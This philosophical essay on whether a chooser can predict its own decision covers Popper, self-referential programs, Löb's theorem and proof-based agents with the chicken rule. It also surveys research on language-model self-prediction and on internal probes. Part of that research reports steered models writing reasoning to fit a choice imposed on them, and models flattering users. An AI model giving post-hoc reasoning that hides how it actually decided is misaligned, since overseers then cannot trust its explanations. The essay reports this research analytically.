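Popper drew no direct conclusion about choice. In *The Open Universe* he called free will the problem behind the book, but Frederick's *Popper and Free Will* (2010) notes that Popper hardly discusses it there and writes instead about the freedom to create works of art and theories. Popper also insisted that indeterminism is not enough for freedom, because an action that happens by chance is not under anyone's control. In a passage from *Conjectures and Refutations* reprinted by The Information Philosopher, he says that denying determinism need not commit us to any doctrine about the will.

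Even if Popper's arguments succeed and Ana is a predictor, they show only that there is something in her future she can't predict. It might be the exact state of her memory when she finishes a forecast, or the precise wording of a thought she will have on Thursday. The arguments don't show that it is her answer to the firm. To show that she can't predict her answer, Popper would have to show that it depends on the details of her future that she can't predict.

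Popper seems to assume something like this when he moves from what a scientist will know to what the scientist will do. According to Baczyński, Popper held that a scientist who can't predict what he will know tomorrow doesn't know how he will act tomorrow either. This is often false. Ana doesn't know what her prospective landlord will tell her on Thursday about the rent, so she doesn't know what she will know by then. But she may be sure that she can afford any likely figure and that she will accept the job whatever he says.

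Popper's argument does apply to one kind of decision, the decision to do something one has not yet thought of. Suppose that on Thursday Ana will first think of asking the firm whether she could work from her present city two days a week, and will decide at once to propose it. She cannot predict this decision on Tuesday, because she would have to describe the proposal, and then she would have thought of it on Tuesday. She can predict only that she may think of something. Similarly, a composer cannot predict tomorrow's melody without thinking of it today, an example that fits Popper's interest in creative work.

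The obstacle disappears, though, once an option has occurred to her. Ana knew from the day the offer came that she could accept or decline. If she took until Friday to decide on the proposal, she would have known of that option since Thursday.

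## What a program can work out about its own output

Suppose a computer program answers the firm in Ana's place. It reads the offer, calculates, and prints 1 to accept or 0 to decline. The program is deterministic because its instructions and the offer fix every step, so anyone with a copy can find out what it will print by running the copy first. A program can also contain a complete description of itself, even though Popper's regress suggests that it couldn't predict its own output because it would have to finish describing itself first.

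### How a program gets its own code

Consider this instruction:

Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Someone who follows these instructions produces an exact copy of them. There is no regress, because the phrase is an instruction to follow when it appears outside the quotation marks and material to copy when it appears inside them.

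The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs of every kind can use this trick. Let p(x) be whatever program p prints when it receives the input x. Kleene's *recursion theorem* states that for every program Q with two inputs there is a program e such that, for every x,

e(x) = Q(e, x).

So whatever Q does with the source code it receives, e does with its own. (If Q never finishes, neither does e.) We can build e in four steps:

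1. For any program q with two inputs, let diag(q) be the program that takes x and runs q on q's own code and x. So diag(q)(x) = q(q, x).
2. Let v be the program that takes q and x, writes out the code of diag(q), and runs Q on that code and x. So v(q, x) = Q(diag(q), x).
3. Let e be diag(v).
4. Then e(x) = v(v, x) = Q(diag(v), x) = Q(e, x).

Programmers can therefore include the step "get your own source code" in any program. The program must still work out from the code what it will print, but this is sometimes easy. Suppose that a program ends with the instruction "print 1", and that nothing before this instruction can print a different answer or run forever. The program can get its code, check this, and store the prediction "1" before it prints anything. The prediction will be correct, so a machine can sometimes predict its own output.

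### A program that prints the opposite

Other programs make predictions of themselves false. Let P be a program that takes the code of any program and always eventually gives 1 or 0 as its prediction of what that program will print. We can use P to build a program, D, that works as follows:

1. Get D's own source code.
2. Run P on it.
3. Print the opposite of P's prediction.

Suppose a program P always finishes and predicts whether any given program will print 0 or 1. We can write a program D that runs P on D's own code and prints the opposite of what P predicts. D finishes because P does, so P is wrong about D. Since we can build such a D for any P, no program that always gives an answer is right about every program that finishes.

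D resembles the counterpredictive devices that Ismael describes, except that it works out the prediction itself, as Scriven's contrary chooser was supposed to do.

If P predicted D by running it, D would run P on D, which would run D again, and so on. P would never give an answer, and D would never print anything.

As with Scriven's contrary chooser, others can still predict D. For example, a program that predicts 1 for any code is right about D whenever D prints 1. The argument also doesn't apply to every program that contains P. A program could run P on its own code and then ignore the result, or print the digit P predicted. D fails to predict itself because it both reads its prediction and prints the opposite digit.

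The argument also shows that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. Alan Turing proved this in 1936. Suppose a program H could solve it. We could then build a predictor that uses H to check whether a program finishes. If the program does finish, the predictor would run it and report what it printed. Otherwise, the predictor would report 0. This predictor would always give an answer, and it would be right about every program that finishes. D shows that no such predictor exists, so H doesn't exist either.

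### Predicting a program before it finishes

Syrakos objects to using the halting problem to explain why some predictions fail. The halting problem is about whether a program will ever do something, with no time limit. We can find out a program's state after a trillion steps by running it for a trillion steps. This is a good objection because most choices, including Ana's, have a deadline.

But a similar argument works with deadlines. Suppose that every program has N steps in which to print its answer, and that a missed deadline counts as 0. Running a program for N steps always reveals its answer, but only once the time is up. Now suppose that P always answers within N − c steps, where c is the number of steps that D needs to get its own code and reverse P's prediction. Then D has time to run P and print the opposite, so P is wrong about D. A method that is right about every program must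 therefore sometimes take more than N − c steps, which is almost the whole time allowed.

A predictor with a much faster computer can avoid this, because D's computer won't finish running P before the deadline. The argument also rules out only a shortcut that works for every program, and many programs are easy to predict quickly. For example, a program that counts to a billion and then prints 1 needs more than a billion steps, but anyone can see what it will print by reading the last line.

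The physicist Seth Lloyd used arguments of this kind to explain why people feel free. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, assumes that whoever or whatever makes a decision, which he calls a decider, is a physical system that obeys the laws of physics. He also assumes that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can simulate those laws. The machine may use random numbers or quantum effects, so he doesn't need determinism. For questions with yes-or-no answers, he states four results:

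1. No general technique can tell whether a decider will come to a decision at all.
2. If deciders have a time limit, any general technique for finding out what they decide must sometimes take longer than they do.
3. A decider that can simulate any computer cannot answer every question about its own future behaviour.
4. If such a decider has a time limit, it takes longer to simulate its decision-making than to go through it.

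To prove the result about time limits, Lloyd adapts a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Let f(d, k) be the answer that decider d gives to problem k within the time limit, or no if it gives none. Let g(k) be the opposite of f(k, k), the answer decider k gives to problem k. If a program could always work out f within the limit, another could work out g within it too, ignoring the moment it takes to reverse an answer. That second program would be one of the deciders, so its answer to the problem with its own number would have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

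Lloyd infers that a decider cannot know its decision beforehand without in effect simulating the whole process that leads to it. This goes further than the proof, which shows that every general method is too slow for some decisions. The proof doesn't identify those decisions, and a particular decision may be easy to foresee. Lloyd's fourth result has the same limitation. Simulating every step of a process may take longer than going through it, but predicting the result doesn't always require a simulation.

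Lloyd himself gives a good example of this. For years he and his wife had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew what he would order. She presumably predicted this from his previous lunches, not by simulating his brain, and he could have done the same. So the theorem doesn't explain why he felt he might order something else.

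Lloyd's "Turing test" consists of four questions that a person or machine answers about itself. Is it a decider? Does it decide by a process that a computer could simulate? Can it at least partly simulate its own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can it predict its own decisions? Lloyd thinks anyone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe they have free will. A thermostat is too simple to simulate itself, but a phone's operating system might pass. Lloyd says anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. But a program could truthfully answer yes to all four if the last question is about most of its decisions, or about the one it is making now.

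### Wolpert's inference devices

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) proves a limit that does not depend on how much a machine can calculate. It starts from a set U of possible histories of the universe. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on U. The function X gives the device's setup in each history, including the question someone has asked it. The function Y gives its answer, which is 1 ("yes") in some histories and −1 ("no") in others.

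Let Γ be any feature of the universe with at least two possible values, such as tomorrow's weather. The device *infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in all histories where X = x,

Y = 1 if and only if Γ = γ.

In other words, for each question of the form "Is it γ?", some way of setting up the device guarantees a correct answer.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a one-line proof of his basic result that every device fails to infer at least one feature with two values. Take the feature to be the device's own answer, Y. To infer Y, the device would need a setup in which it answers yes if and only if it answers no. Adding a second device to handle the question the first can't answer doesn't help because, as with Agassi's pair of predictors, the two make up a larger device with the same problem.

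He also proves that two devices cannot infer each other if they are *distinguishable*, meaning every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other. Suppose Ana and her sister are such devices, with answers Y₁ and Y₂. If Ana can infer her sister's answer, some setup of Ana guarantees that Y₁ = Y₂. If her sister can infer Ana's, some setup of her sister guarantees that Y₂ = −Y₁. Some history contains both setups, and in it Ana's answer would have to be both the same as her sister's and its opposite.

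These proofs assume nothing about the laws of physics, the speed of light or the power of computers. The definition of inference is also broad enough to include a device that gives the right answer by accident. Time doesn't appear in the definition. Wolpert notes that the results still hold if the device answers after the event it is predicting, and that they also apply to memory and observation.

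This generality makes the results less relevant to choice. In Wolpert's sense, a device that cannot infer its own answer in advance cannot infer it afterwards either, because the limit arises when the answer has to be about itself. Nobody concludes from this that people can't know what they chose yesterday.

A program can infer its own choice if the choice and the prediction are separate outputs. Suppose a program accepts any salary above 50,000 and also controls a light that can show yes or no. If someone asks whether it will accept, it can show yes when the salary is above 50,000 and no otherwise. If someone asks whether it will decline, it can show the opposite. The program therefore infers its own choice. Wolpert proves more generally that, for any feature of the universe, some possible device infers it.

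Wolpert considers MacKay's and Popper's earlier arguments informal. He also disputes MacKay's claim that a prediction cannot account for how learning it would affect the chooser, since engineers design control systems that adjust for the effects of their own outputs. But no adjustment can make an announced prediction correct if the chooser always acts contrary to it.

### Running the choice twice

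A program can predict its own choice by running its decision procedure twice. Let C be the procedure that weighs the job offer. The program runs C, stores the result as a prediction, runs C again, and prints the second result. If C is deterministic, both runs use the same data, and the second run ignores the stored prediction, the results will match. The program therefore has a correct prediction before the second run begins. This is consistent with the limit on fast prediction, because making the prediction took as long as running C.

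But the program may already have decided before the second run. The first run weighed the same reasons in the same way, so the second may only repeat its decision, as the swimmer does in Kapitan's example.

The first run wasn't the decision, because a decision settles what to do and leaves an intention, and the stored result does neither. Nothing reads that result, so if someone changes it from "accept" to "decline" between the runs, the program still prints "accept". If the firm halves the pay between the runs and the second run uses the new figure, the program may print "decline" even though the stored result is still "accept".

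If we change the program to stop after the first run and print the stored result, the same calculation does determine the answer. So to tell whether a run of C is a decision, we have to know both what happens during the run and what the program does with the result.

If programs can know things and make decisions, this program is a counterexample to Ginet's claim that nobody can know what she will decide before deciding it. But it doesn't refute the certainty thesis, which concerns only certainty that a chooser is aware of. The program stores its prediction in memory without reading it, so the prediction is like Mr. Hawkins's forgotten plan to go bowling.

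If the second run instead reads the stored prediction, the two runs have different inputs, so they can give different results even though C is deterministic. Suppose C scores accepting at 10 and declining at 7, as in the example of Scriven's contrary chooser, and then adjusts the scores based on the prediction. The first run has no prediction to read, so its scores stay at 10 and 7, and the program stores "accept".

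| How C uses the prediction | Result after reading "accept" | Result if it had read "decline" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Accept (10 to 7) | Accept (10 to 7) |
| Adds 2 to the other option | Accept (10 to 9) | Accept (12 to 7) |
| Adds 4 to the other option | Decline (11 to 10) | Accept (14 to 7) |
| Adds 4 to the predicted option | Accept (14 to 7) | Decline (11 to 10) |

A program complies with a prediction if it adds 4 to the predicted option, and defies it if it adds 4 to the other option. The complying program stores "accept" only because its first run had no prediction to read. A more thorough program could run C with each possible prediction and keep one that comes true.

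C, the program that adds 2 to the other option, most resembles Ana when she believes her sister. It reads a correct prediction of its own output, takes it into account along with the pay and the work, and still prints what was predicted. But a program can read a prediction without being certain of it. C treats the stored word as one more number to add, whereas an agent that chooses by searching for proofs about its own output relies on what it proves.

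### When a language model is deterministic

Researchers have tested self-prediction in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), adds one token to the text, and repeats the calculation. Even if it always adds the most probable token, a setting known as temperature zero, its output may not be the same every time.

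In practice, a language model often doesn't produce the same output each time it gets the same input. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the results of the arithmetic. Each calculation may be deterministic for a given batch, but the user doesn't know what else is in the batch. The company Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that stops the other requests from affecting the results. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B then produced identical output in 1,000 runs, but the server processed about 61.5% less text in the same time. Other engineers later reduced the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why people use deterministic models mainly for debugging and verification.

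Models can also be deterministic when they choose tokens at random, because computers usually generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed. *CoRun* (2026) tested three models with a fixed seed and moderately random token choices. Each model gave the same answers to 32 prompts whether it processed them one at a time or all together. So a model's output usually varies because of a hidden input, such as the seed or the batch, while the program itself is still deterministic.

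### Whether models predict themselves better than outsiders do

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to answer questions about what they would do. For example, a model might have to give the second character of the answer it would write to a prompt, or say whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers then gave the model the prompt itself in a separate conversation, at temperature zero, and compared its answer with the prediction. The model couldn't write out its reasoning before predicting.

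The researchers also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model's predictions about itself rested only on those facts, the second should predict it about as well. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. When they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

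Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict a property of its answer by simulating the answer internally and then working out the property. This would be like the first run of C, but within the calculation of a single token. It would also explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict something about a long text, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. A model needs many rounds of calculation to write a story and can't fit them all into one.

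*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the advantage over outsiders may come from differences between the two models and not from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related objection, that models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that Binder's results may show a model simulating itself, but deny that this would amount to monitoring its own internal states. That distinction matters for whether models introspect, but simulating oneself is enough to foresee a choice, as the program that runs C twice shows.

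Later experiments have had mixed results. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without training them to predict themselves. On average, the models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested models' explanations of their own behaviour. These helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations from outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger.

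Two other papers found no such advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and each did as well on claims about the other model as that model did itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how often they would behave in certain ways. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was only 0.24. When they instead saw a record of their past behaviour, the kind of evidence Ana's sister relies on, the correlation was 0.19, while another model that read the same record achieved 0.28.

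The papers measured different things, so they don't flatly contradict each other. A model may be able to simulate its next word without knowing how often it will flatter people over hundreds of conversations. Binder and colleagues found something similar when they trained Llama to predict whether it would give in to a user's doubts about its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

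In one test, Naphade and colleagues examined whether models could predict a decision before deliberating. They gave models ethical dilemmas with two options and recorded what the models chose after writing out their reasoning. In separate runs, the models predicted, without any written reasoning, what they would choose after reasoning. The team also recorded the models' immediate answers. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were, so it had some information about where its reasoning would lead, beyond its first reaction.

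### Reading a choice before the reasoning

Researchers can also try to predict a model's choice from its internal state by training a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier, on numbers recorded inside the model. A common score for a probe is the chance that it ranks a random case of one choice above a random case of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether two models would decide to use a software tool. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 on both sets of test questions. These early predictions matched the probes' predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

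The researchers then altered the models' internal states to push them towards or away from using a tool. The strongest pushes changed between 11% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model, the test and the direction. The models often wrote reasoning to fit the new choice. One model refused a request to play the song "Baby Shark" because its only tool set the volume. After the push, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

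This suggests that the early state helps cause the choice, but it doesn't show that the model had already decided. Ana's fondness for interesting work also helps cause her decision, and her sister can use it to predict that decision before Ana has made it. Some early predictions differed from the later ones, which suggests that the reasoning sometimes changed the result.

How early a probe can read the choice depends on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested five small models before they wrote any reasoning. Probes scored at least 0.988 on questions about anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where written reasoning helped the models most. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in two much larger models. Probes could read answers to easy factual questions early in the reasoning, while hard science questions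 seemed to require actual reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (2026), for at least the first three-quarters of the reasoning, probes did little better than a classifier that saw only the text (0.64 to 0.68), but they scored 0.976 at the end.

A probe that finds an answer in a model's internal state may have found only the next word, not a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that the state must contain information about the word the model is about to write, even if that word isn't its final answer. They looked at puzzles in which the model Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate before reaching the right one. Just before the model mentioned the wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, but another identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. With a different model,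 task and probe, the final answer was the easier of the two to identify.

### Why these experiments do not test the certainty thesis

None of these papers addresses the claim that a chooser cannot be certain of a choice it is still making. In Binder's experiments, the model predicts its answer in one conversation and gives it in another, so the run that makes the choice never receives the prediction. It is like the second run of C when it ignores the stored result, or like Ana before her sister phones. If the prediction appeared in the same conversation, it would become part of the input and might change the answer. A probe's reading also goes to the researchers, not the model.

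To test the thesis, researchers would have to give a model a prediction before it chose, make sure it was certain of the prediction, and see whether it still weighed the reasons. Adding a prediction to the prompt is easy, but it is much harder to show that the model has ruled out every other answer, because a model can write that it is certain to decline while still giving "accept" a substantial probability.

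## Agents that choose by proving theorems about themselves

A program can read a correct prediction of its own output and still choose well if it treats the prediction as one more number to add. Other programs choose by proving theorems about what they will get from each option. If such a program also uses its own source code in its proofs, it may prove which option it will choose, and this can make it choose badly.

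### Choosing between 5 and 10 dollars

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that must take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill and wants only money. The agent is a program, A, and its world is another program, U, which runs A and pays out whatever A takes. A has the source code of both. "A = 10" means that A takes the 10, and "U = 10" means that U pays 10 dollars.

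A spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. The proofs use a formal system, S, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also describe what programs do.

The arrow stands for "if … then" in the logician's sense, in which the statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If Ana accepts the job, the statement "if Ana declines, the moon will fall into the sea" is true in this sense, because its first part is false. If A searches for long enough, it takes the 5, even though U's code gives 5 for taking the 5 and 10 for taking the 10.

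Let P be the statement "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)", and suppose that S proves P.

1. A finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, A takes the 5.
2. U pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A does not take the 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. So if S proves P, then P is true.

This does not yet show that S proves P. *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, closes the gap: if S proves "If S proves P, then P", then S proves P. The four steps rely only on the code of A and U, so S can carry them out. S therefore proves P, and A finds the proof and takes the 5. (Strictly, the proof of P must be short enough for A to find. Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length in 2016.)

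Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no mistake. "If I take the 10, I get 0" is true because A takes the 5, and A takes the 5 because it has proved that statement. More thinking wouldn't help A, because everything it could check is correct.

### Why Löb's theorem holds

Let □P mean "S proves P". The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability, which the logic-course chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* traces to a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays:

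- If S proves P, then S proves □P.
- S proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- S proves □P → □□P.

Suppose that S proves □P → P. By the same trick that lets a program contain its own code, we can write a sentence L that S proves equivalent to "If S proves L, then P", or □L → P. Then:

1. S proves L → (□L → P).
2. So, by the first two facts, S proves □L → (□□L → □P).
3. By the third fact, S proves □L → □□L, so S proves □L → □P.
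4. S proves □P → P, so S proves □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so S proves L, and therefore □L.
6. From steps 4 and 5, S proves P.

By Löb's theorem, S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true" only when S already proves P. If S proves this for every statement P, it therefore proves every statement and is inconsistent. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief also become inconsistent if they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and it proposes two logics that avoid this.

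### How foreknowledge does the damage

In Benson-Tilsen's version, *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014), the agent's foreknowledge explicitly comes first. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a theory of choice that these agents are meant to make precise.) The agent searches for the value of each action separately. Suppose S proves that the agent will take the 5. Then S also proves that the agent won't take the 10, and so proves "A = 10 → U = 0". If the agent finds this proof before it finds one of "A = 10 → U = 10", it assigns the 10 a value of 0 and takes the 5. With this search order, then, if S proves that the agent will take the 5, the agent does take it. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves that the agent will take the 5.

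This reasoning depends on the order in which the agent finds proofs, and S must be able to prove facts about that order. Otherwise a parallel argument would show that the agent takes the 10, and S would be inconsistent. Someone else can also control the order. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that gets its proofs from a malicious search program. The agent checks each proof for errors, but the misleading proof is valid.

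On Levi's view, Ana loses the option of declining the job when her sister convinces her that she will accept it. She does not infer that declining would leave her penniless, so her foreknowledge doesn't change her reasons. The agent still compares both options, but it uses the fact that it won't take the 10 to work out what the 10 is worth, so its foreknowledge gives it a bad reason for acting.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that people can also have odd thoughts about options they know they won't take. Someone who knows she will take the 10 might think she would have to be blind to take the 5. This does no harm, because she still sees that the 5 is worth less. The agent, however, draws its odd conclusion about the better option, so it never takes that option or finds out its real value.

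Making the agent slightly uncertain does not reliably help. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent is confident that it will take the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would also make it insane and have many other bad results. Because its probability of going right is above zero, the agent can calculate the expected value of doing so, but the result is the value of going right while insane. It therefore goes left every time, even if the right-hand path is better.

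Searching for short proofs first helps in the simplest case, because the proofs that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10 are very short. But if we replace U with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may be spurious.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair called *playing chicken with the universe*. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), a post by Vladimir Slepnev, uses it as follows:

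1. Go through the actions in a fixed order. If S proves that A ≠ a for some action a, do a immediately.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff u for each action a such that S proves A = a → U = u.
3. Do the action with the highest payoff.

The first instruction is the *chicken rule*. It makes the agent defy any proof that it won't do something. In practice the agent never has to, as we can show for an agent that searches only for proofs up to a certain length:

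1. Suppose the agent finds a proof that A ≠ a.
2. It then does a, so A = a.
3. The agent's run is a finite calculation, and S can prove the result of any finite calculation by going through it step by step. So S proves that A = a.
4. S now proves both A = a and A ≠ a, so S is inconsistent.

If S is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof. It also never finds a proof that it will take the 10, provided its search is long enough to include the one further step from "A = 10" to "A ≠ 5". It therefore cannot learn from its search which bill it will take.

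The chicken rule also blocks the spurious proof. S proves "A = 10 → U = 10" from U's code. If S also proved "A = 10 → U = 0", it would prove A ≠ 10, and the rule would make the agent take the 10. If the agent's search is limited, the rule has to cover longer proofs than the search for payoffs does, because joining two proofs of up to n symbols each can give a proof of A ≠ 10 that is slightly longer than 2n symbols.

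### Limited and unlimited searches

An agent with a limited search eventually stops searching and takes the 10. S can therefore prove that A = 10, by a proof that traces the agent's whole run. This doesn't contradict the result above, because that proof is too long for the agent to find. For example, if S's language has 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and a proof that traced a search through all of them would have to cover each one. S may have shorter proofs that A = 10, but if S is consistent, none is short enough for the agent to find.

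A stronger system, S plus the axiom that S is consistent, can prove in a few lines that the chicken rule never comes into effect, that the agent finds only the real payoffs, and that it takes the 10. The agent cannot use this argument itself, because by Gödel's theorem S cannot prove its own consistency unless S is inconsistent.

Slepnev's agent can search for proofs of any length. It uses a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given ordinary program will finish, and therefore whether S has a proof of a given statement. If S proved that A = 10, it would also prove that A ≠ 5, and the agent would then take the 5, making "A = 10" false. So if everything S proves is true, S has no proof that A = 10.

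This assumption is stronger than consistency, but consistency is enough to rule out a proof that A ≠ 10 if the agent applies the chicken rule to the 10 first. If S proves that A ≠ 10, the agent takes the 10. By the first fact about provability, S can prove that it has this proof, and so can prove that A = 10, which makes S inconsistent.

The consistency of S isn't enough to rule out a proof that A ≠ 5. Given such a proof, the agent chooses 5 only if S has no proof that A ≠ 10. A consistent S cannot prove that it has no proof of A ≠ 10, because it would then have proved its own consistency. So S could prove the falsehood that A ≠ 5 without contradicting itself. Readers of Slepnev's post worked out that, with two actions, such a proof is ruled out if S remains consistent when we add the axiom that S is consistent.

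| Agent's search | Does S prove that A = 10? | Who can prove it before the agent acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Yes, but only with proofs too long for the agent to find | Someone with enough extra time, or with the axiom that S is consistent |
| Unlimited, with a halting oracle | No | Someone with a stronger system |

Every version of the agent can be predicted, but not with proofs in the system it uses to choose. If S is Peano arithmetic, for example, the usual axioms of set theory are strong enough to prove what the agent will do. If the agent used set theory instead, the chicken rule would apply to proofs in set theory, and an onlooker would need a still stronger system to predict the choice.

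### The agent and MacKay's chooser

MacKay thought that onlookers could be right to believe a prediction of Ana's choice even though Ana would not be mistaken to reject it. The agent's position looks similar, because an onlooker can prove that the agent will take the 10 and the agent cannot. But being an onlooker is not an advantage by itself, since another program that uses S and searches only as far as the agent does will also fail to find the proof. An onlooker with a longer search or better axioms can succeed, even if it is what Rummens and Cuypers call an embedded predictor, as long as it doesn't interfere with the agent.

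The agent may also be mistaken to reject the onlooker's prediction, contrary to what MacKay claimed about choosers. Suppose the onlooker stores the message "You will take the 10" in the agent's memory, without a proof. The chicken rule reacts only to proofs in S, so the message does not trigger it. If nothing else in the agent's code uses the message, the agent takes the 10 whether it marks the message as true or false, so the prediction is correct either way.

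The result is different if the agent believes a statement by adding it to its axioms. If it adds "A = 10", it can immediately prove that A ≠ 5. If it then applies the chicken rule to the 5 first, it takes the 5 and makes the new axiom false. In that case the prediction is like MacKay's description D of Ana's brain, which is correct only as long as she doesn't believe it. So whether MacKay's conclusion holds for this agent depends on what the agent does with its beliefs.

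MacKay's reason is that Ana's brain changes whenever her beliefs do. That would also apply to any chooser whose beliefs are physical states. The agent doesn't know its choice because someone wrote a rule into its code.

### A rule that someone has to write

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. An agent that immediately takes any action it gives zero probability may still give some actions an infinitely small probability, which is almost as bad.

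Still, Benson-Tilsen proves that, within one class of simple agents, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best choice. These agents try the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and record the first one that S proves. If S proves a wrong payoff for an action, it follows that the agent won't take that action. S then proves every payoff for it, and the agent records whichever it tried first. To guarantee the best choice whatever the real payoffs are, the agent has to try the highest possible payoff first. It then records that payoff for any action it provably won't take, which has the same effect as the chicken rule.

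*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that works similarly. It starts with the best possible payoff and looks for an action that S proves will lead to it. If it finds none, it moves on to the next best payoff. In the choice between 5 and 10 dollars, a small detail determines whether this agent can know its action in advance.

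Suppose the agent tries the 5 before the 10 for each payoff. If S proved A ≠ 5, S would also prove "A = 5 → U = 10", and the agent would take the 5, contradicting the proof. So a consistent S cannot prove A ≠ 5, and the agent cannot know in advance that it will take the 10.

Now suppose the agent tries the 10 first. S proves "A = 10 → U = 10" from U's code, so the agent takes the 10 immediately. S can also prove that the agent does this, and therefore that A = 10. The agent could look up this proof before acting and would still take the 10, because 10 is the best possible payoff and nothing it proves about the 5 could make the 5 look better. An agent that chooses by proving theorems about itself can therefore know its choice in advance without being misled.

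Soares and Fallenstein's argument in that paper allows for this exception. Their longer paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), overlooks it and concludes that Peano arithmetic can never prove that such an agent avoids an action.

### Misleading proofs that survive

The chicken rule guarantees a good choice only if S can prove what each action really leads to. Suppose the 10-dollar bill is worth 10 dollars if S is consistent and nothing if it isn't. S is consistent, so the bill is worth 10 dollars, but S cannot prove this. Take an agent with a halting oracle that first applies the chicken rule to taking the 10. Let Q be "A = 10 → U = 0", and suppose S proves Q.

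1. If S also proves that A ≠ 10, the agent takes the 10. As we saw, this happens only if S is inconsistent. The bill is then worthless, so Q is true.
2. If the chicken rule makes the agent take the 5, Q is true because the agent doesn't take the 10.
3. If the chicken rule doesn't apply, the agent values the 10 at 0 and the 5 at 5. It takes the 5, so Q is again true.

S can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves Q. The agent therefore takes the 5, although the 10 was worth more. As far as S can prove, the agent would take the 10 only if its logic had broken down, much as the agent on the left-hand path would go right only if a cosmic ray hit it.

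An agent can also be misled about other agents. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using their procedure to advise a program that always outputs Low. The options High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. S easily proves that the program won't output Med, and therefore that Med would be worth 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med. Giving the procedure a chicken rule for its own actions wouldn't help, because the program it advises has no such rule.

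### Choosing without asking what one will do

Other designs avoid the problem without keeping the agent ignorant. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), the computer scientist John McCarthy describes a deterministic agent with two parts. One part lists the available actions and works out the result of each, without considering which one the agent will take. The other part picks the action with the best result.

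McCarthy writes Result(a, s) for the situation that follows if someone does a in situation s. The rule for choosing between two actions is then:

Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the actor prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

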